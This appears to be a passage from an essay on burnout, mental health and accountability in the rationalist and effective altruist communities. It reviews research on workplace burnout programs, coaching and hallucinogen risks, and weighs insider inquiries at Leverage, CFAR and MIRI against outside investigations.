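Researchers have tested burnout programs most thoroughly on doctors. Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) combined 19 controlled studies with a total of about 1,550 doctors. Programs aimed at individual doctors, such as mindfulness training, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations, which left the average participant better off than 57% of the comparison group. Programs that changed the organization reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations, which left the average participant better off than 67% of the comparison group. Most of the organizational programs rearranged shifts or cut workloads. There were few of them, so the size of the gap between the two types of program is uncertain.

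In survey data from 46,336 workers at 233 British organizations, William Fleming (2024) found that people who had used individual programs such as resilience training and wellbeing apps were generally no better off than colleagues who hadn't. Those who signed up may have been more stressed to begin with, which would hide a real benefit. Still, managers should probably try reducing workloads before offering resilience courses.

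Shorter hours also look promising. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 141 organizations that tried a four-day week without cutting pay. Burnout fell over six months among their 2,896 employees, but not in the same way at 12 companies that kept their old hours. However, the organizations volunteered, and their employees had a reason to give answers that would let them keep the extra day off.

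This evidence favors changes like those Leverage reported over telling overworked people to think differently. It applies less well to MIRI, where Taylor had no trouble with her schedule. None of these programs tried to help people who believed that everyone might die if their work failed, and such people may spend the extra day off in a four-day week worrying about AI.

### Help outside the organizations

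Outside help has some experimental support too. Liselotte Dyrbye and colleagues (2019) offered professional coaching by telephone to a randomly chosen half of 88 physicians. After about five months, the share with burnout had fallen by 17 percentage points among those with a coach and risen by 5 among the others. The study was small, and the second group knew they weren't getting coaching. A coach or therapist with no stake in the employer also lets clients talk about their boss without the boss hearing of it, a benefit the trial didn't measure.

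A former Leverage employee recalled seeing an outside counselor while working there and discussing both the job and the research, without feeling that this broke the secrecy policy. Colleagues who read the policy more strictly might have been afraid to do the same. An employer can remove this doubt by stating in its confidentiality agreement that staff may tell a therapist anything about how work affects them.

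No trial has tested the rule that supervisors shouldn't act as therapists, and probably none ever will, since no ethics board would let researchers assign people to be treated by their bosses. The rule rests on long professional experience, reflected in the ethical guidelines that Salamon cited when she admitted that CFAR had got debugging wrong. The testimony from Leverage and CFAR also supports it, and following it has little downside.

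There is good evidence that drugs are dangerous, but little evidence that warnings reduce the danger. Daniel Myran and colleagues (2024) used health records from Ontario to follow people who had needed emergency care after taking hallucinogens. Within three years, they were about 3.5 times as likely as the general population to be diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, after allowing for other drug use and mental illness. These people may already have been more vulnerable, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference. D.A.R.E., a program in which police officers teach American schoolchildren about drugs, had almost no effect on drug use across 11 studies. Adults who like reading medical papers may respond to warnings better than schoolchildren do, but it will be hard for written warnings to counter a group that promotes drugs to its members as a way to become more rational.

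In the 2025 discussion, a LessWrong user from Vienna proposed a short guide for newcomers to the dangers around the community, like the safety training at an ordinary company. The user admitted to being too lazy to write it, and nobody else has written it. Adele Lopez wanted people to learn techniques for staying mentally stable before they tried to change their deepest beliefs. Ben Pace decided during the conversation that his team at Lightcone would check on how people were coping at its residency for writers. He also said that Lightcone regularly excluded people from events for bad behavior, which many in the community had once been reluctant to do.

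Part of the difficulty is the community's size. Salamon tried to keep track of mental health crises across the community until about 2018, when she mostly stopped, partly because it had grown too large. Lopez compared the community with a Mormon ward, a congregation whose bishop gives nearly every active member a job. Salamon noted that a ward usually has only 200 to 500 members, many of them in families, while the Bay Area community was much larger and most people in it lived without family. She doubted that anyone saw looking after the community as their main duty.

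Effective altruists have someone whose job includes taking complaints. When Leverage asked for reports by email in 2021, a commenter suggested sending them instead to Julia Wise, a trained social worker at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had no connection to Leverage. Another commenter pointed out that Wise had once forwarded a confidential draft criticizing a prominent effective altruist's book to a member of his team. She had apologized and called it careless. Several people said they would still trust her with a report about Leverage. That was reasonable, since mishandling a book review is little evidence of how she would treat a report of abuse. But the episode shows why a complaint about the movement's leaders needs to go to someone who doesn't work with them.

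### The community as its own judge

Outside critics renewed this objection in autumn 2026, as rationalist warnings about AI were reaching a much larger public. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) describes a social scene whose friendships, funding and romantic relationships run through the institutions that ask for the public's trust, and titles one section "Who checks the checkers". In *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) also describes "failures of accountability" and argues that leaving such a close community means losing a social world. If so, reporting harm is riskiest for the people who are best placed to do it.

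The record mostly supports them. Leverage ran its own inquiry, and CFAR did its own postmortem. People argued over Taylor's account on LessWrong, which belongs to the same community. A rationalist wrote the investigation in Asterisk, and their interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. Lydia Laurenson had outside fact-checkers for her history of Leverage, but some of the people in it were her close friends.

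The best reply is that insiders learned things an outsider probably couldn't have. Asterisk's writer spoke to ten people from the groups in question and credits that closeness with "an unprecedented level of access and honesty". Current and former employees of MIRI and CFAR publicly contradicted one another on LessWrong, and Salamon admitted to practices that most employers would have tried to hide. Someone who had not much enjoyed working for either organization thought these comments were a sincere attempt to find the truth, and contrasted them with the way Leverage's staff had defended its reputation. Kleske also cites reporting by an outsider, Ellen Huet of *Bloomberg Businessweek*.

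This is a good answer to the charge that the community hid what happened, but it doesn't deal with accountability. Commenters can't force an organization to hand over documents or change anything, and they can't protect a witness whose next job depends on the people reading the thread. Comment threads aren't neutral, either. One commenter reported seeing people from Leverage ostracized at social events, and said that no one who had a good experience at Leverage could safely speak up. Leverage Research complains that some of its critics competed with it for donors. Whether or not that influenced them, an outside investigator would have helped Leverage as well as the people it hurt.

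Organizations of this kind can commission outside investigations. In 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to examine how it had handled a complaint of sexual misconduct against a member of its board. A law firm works for its client, so the client should agree beforehand to publish the findings and let former employees speak freely. Neither MIRI nor CFAR appears to have commissioned a similar investigation of the years that Taylor described.
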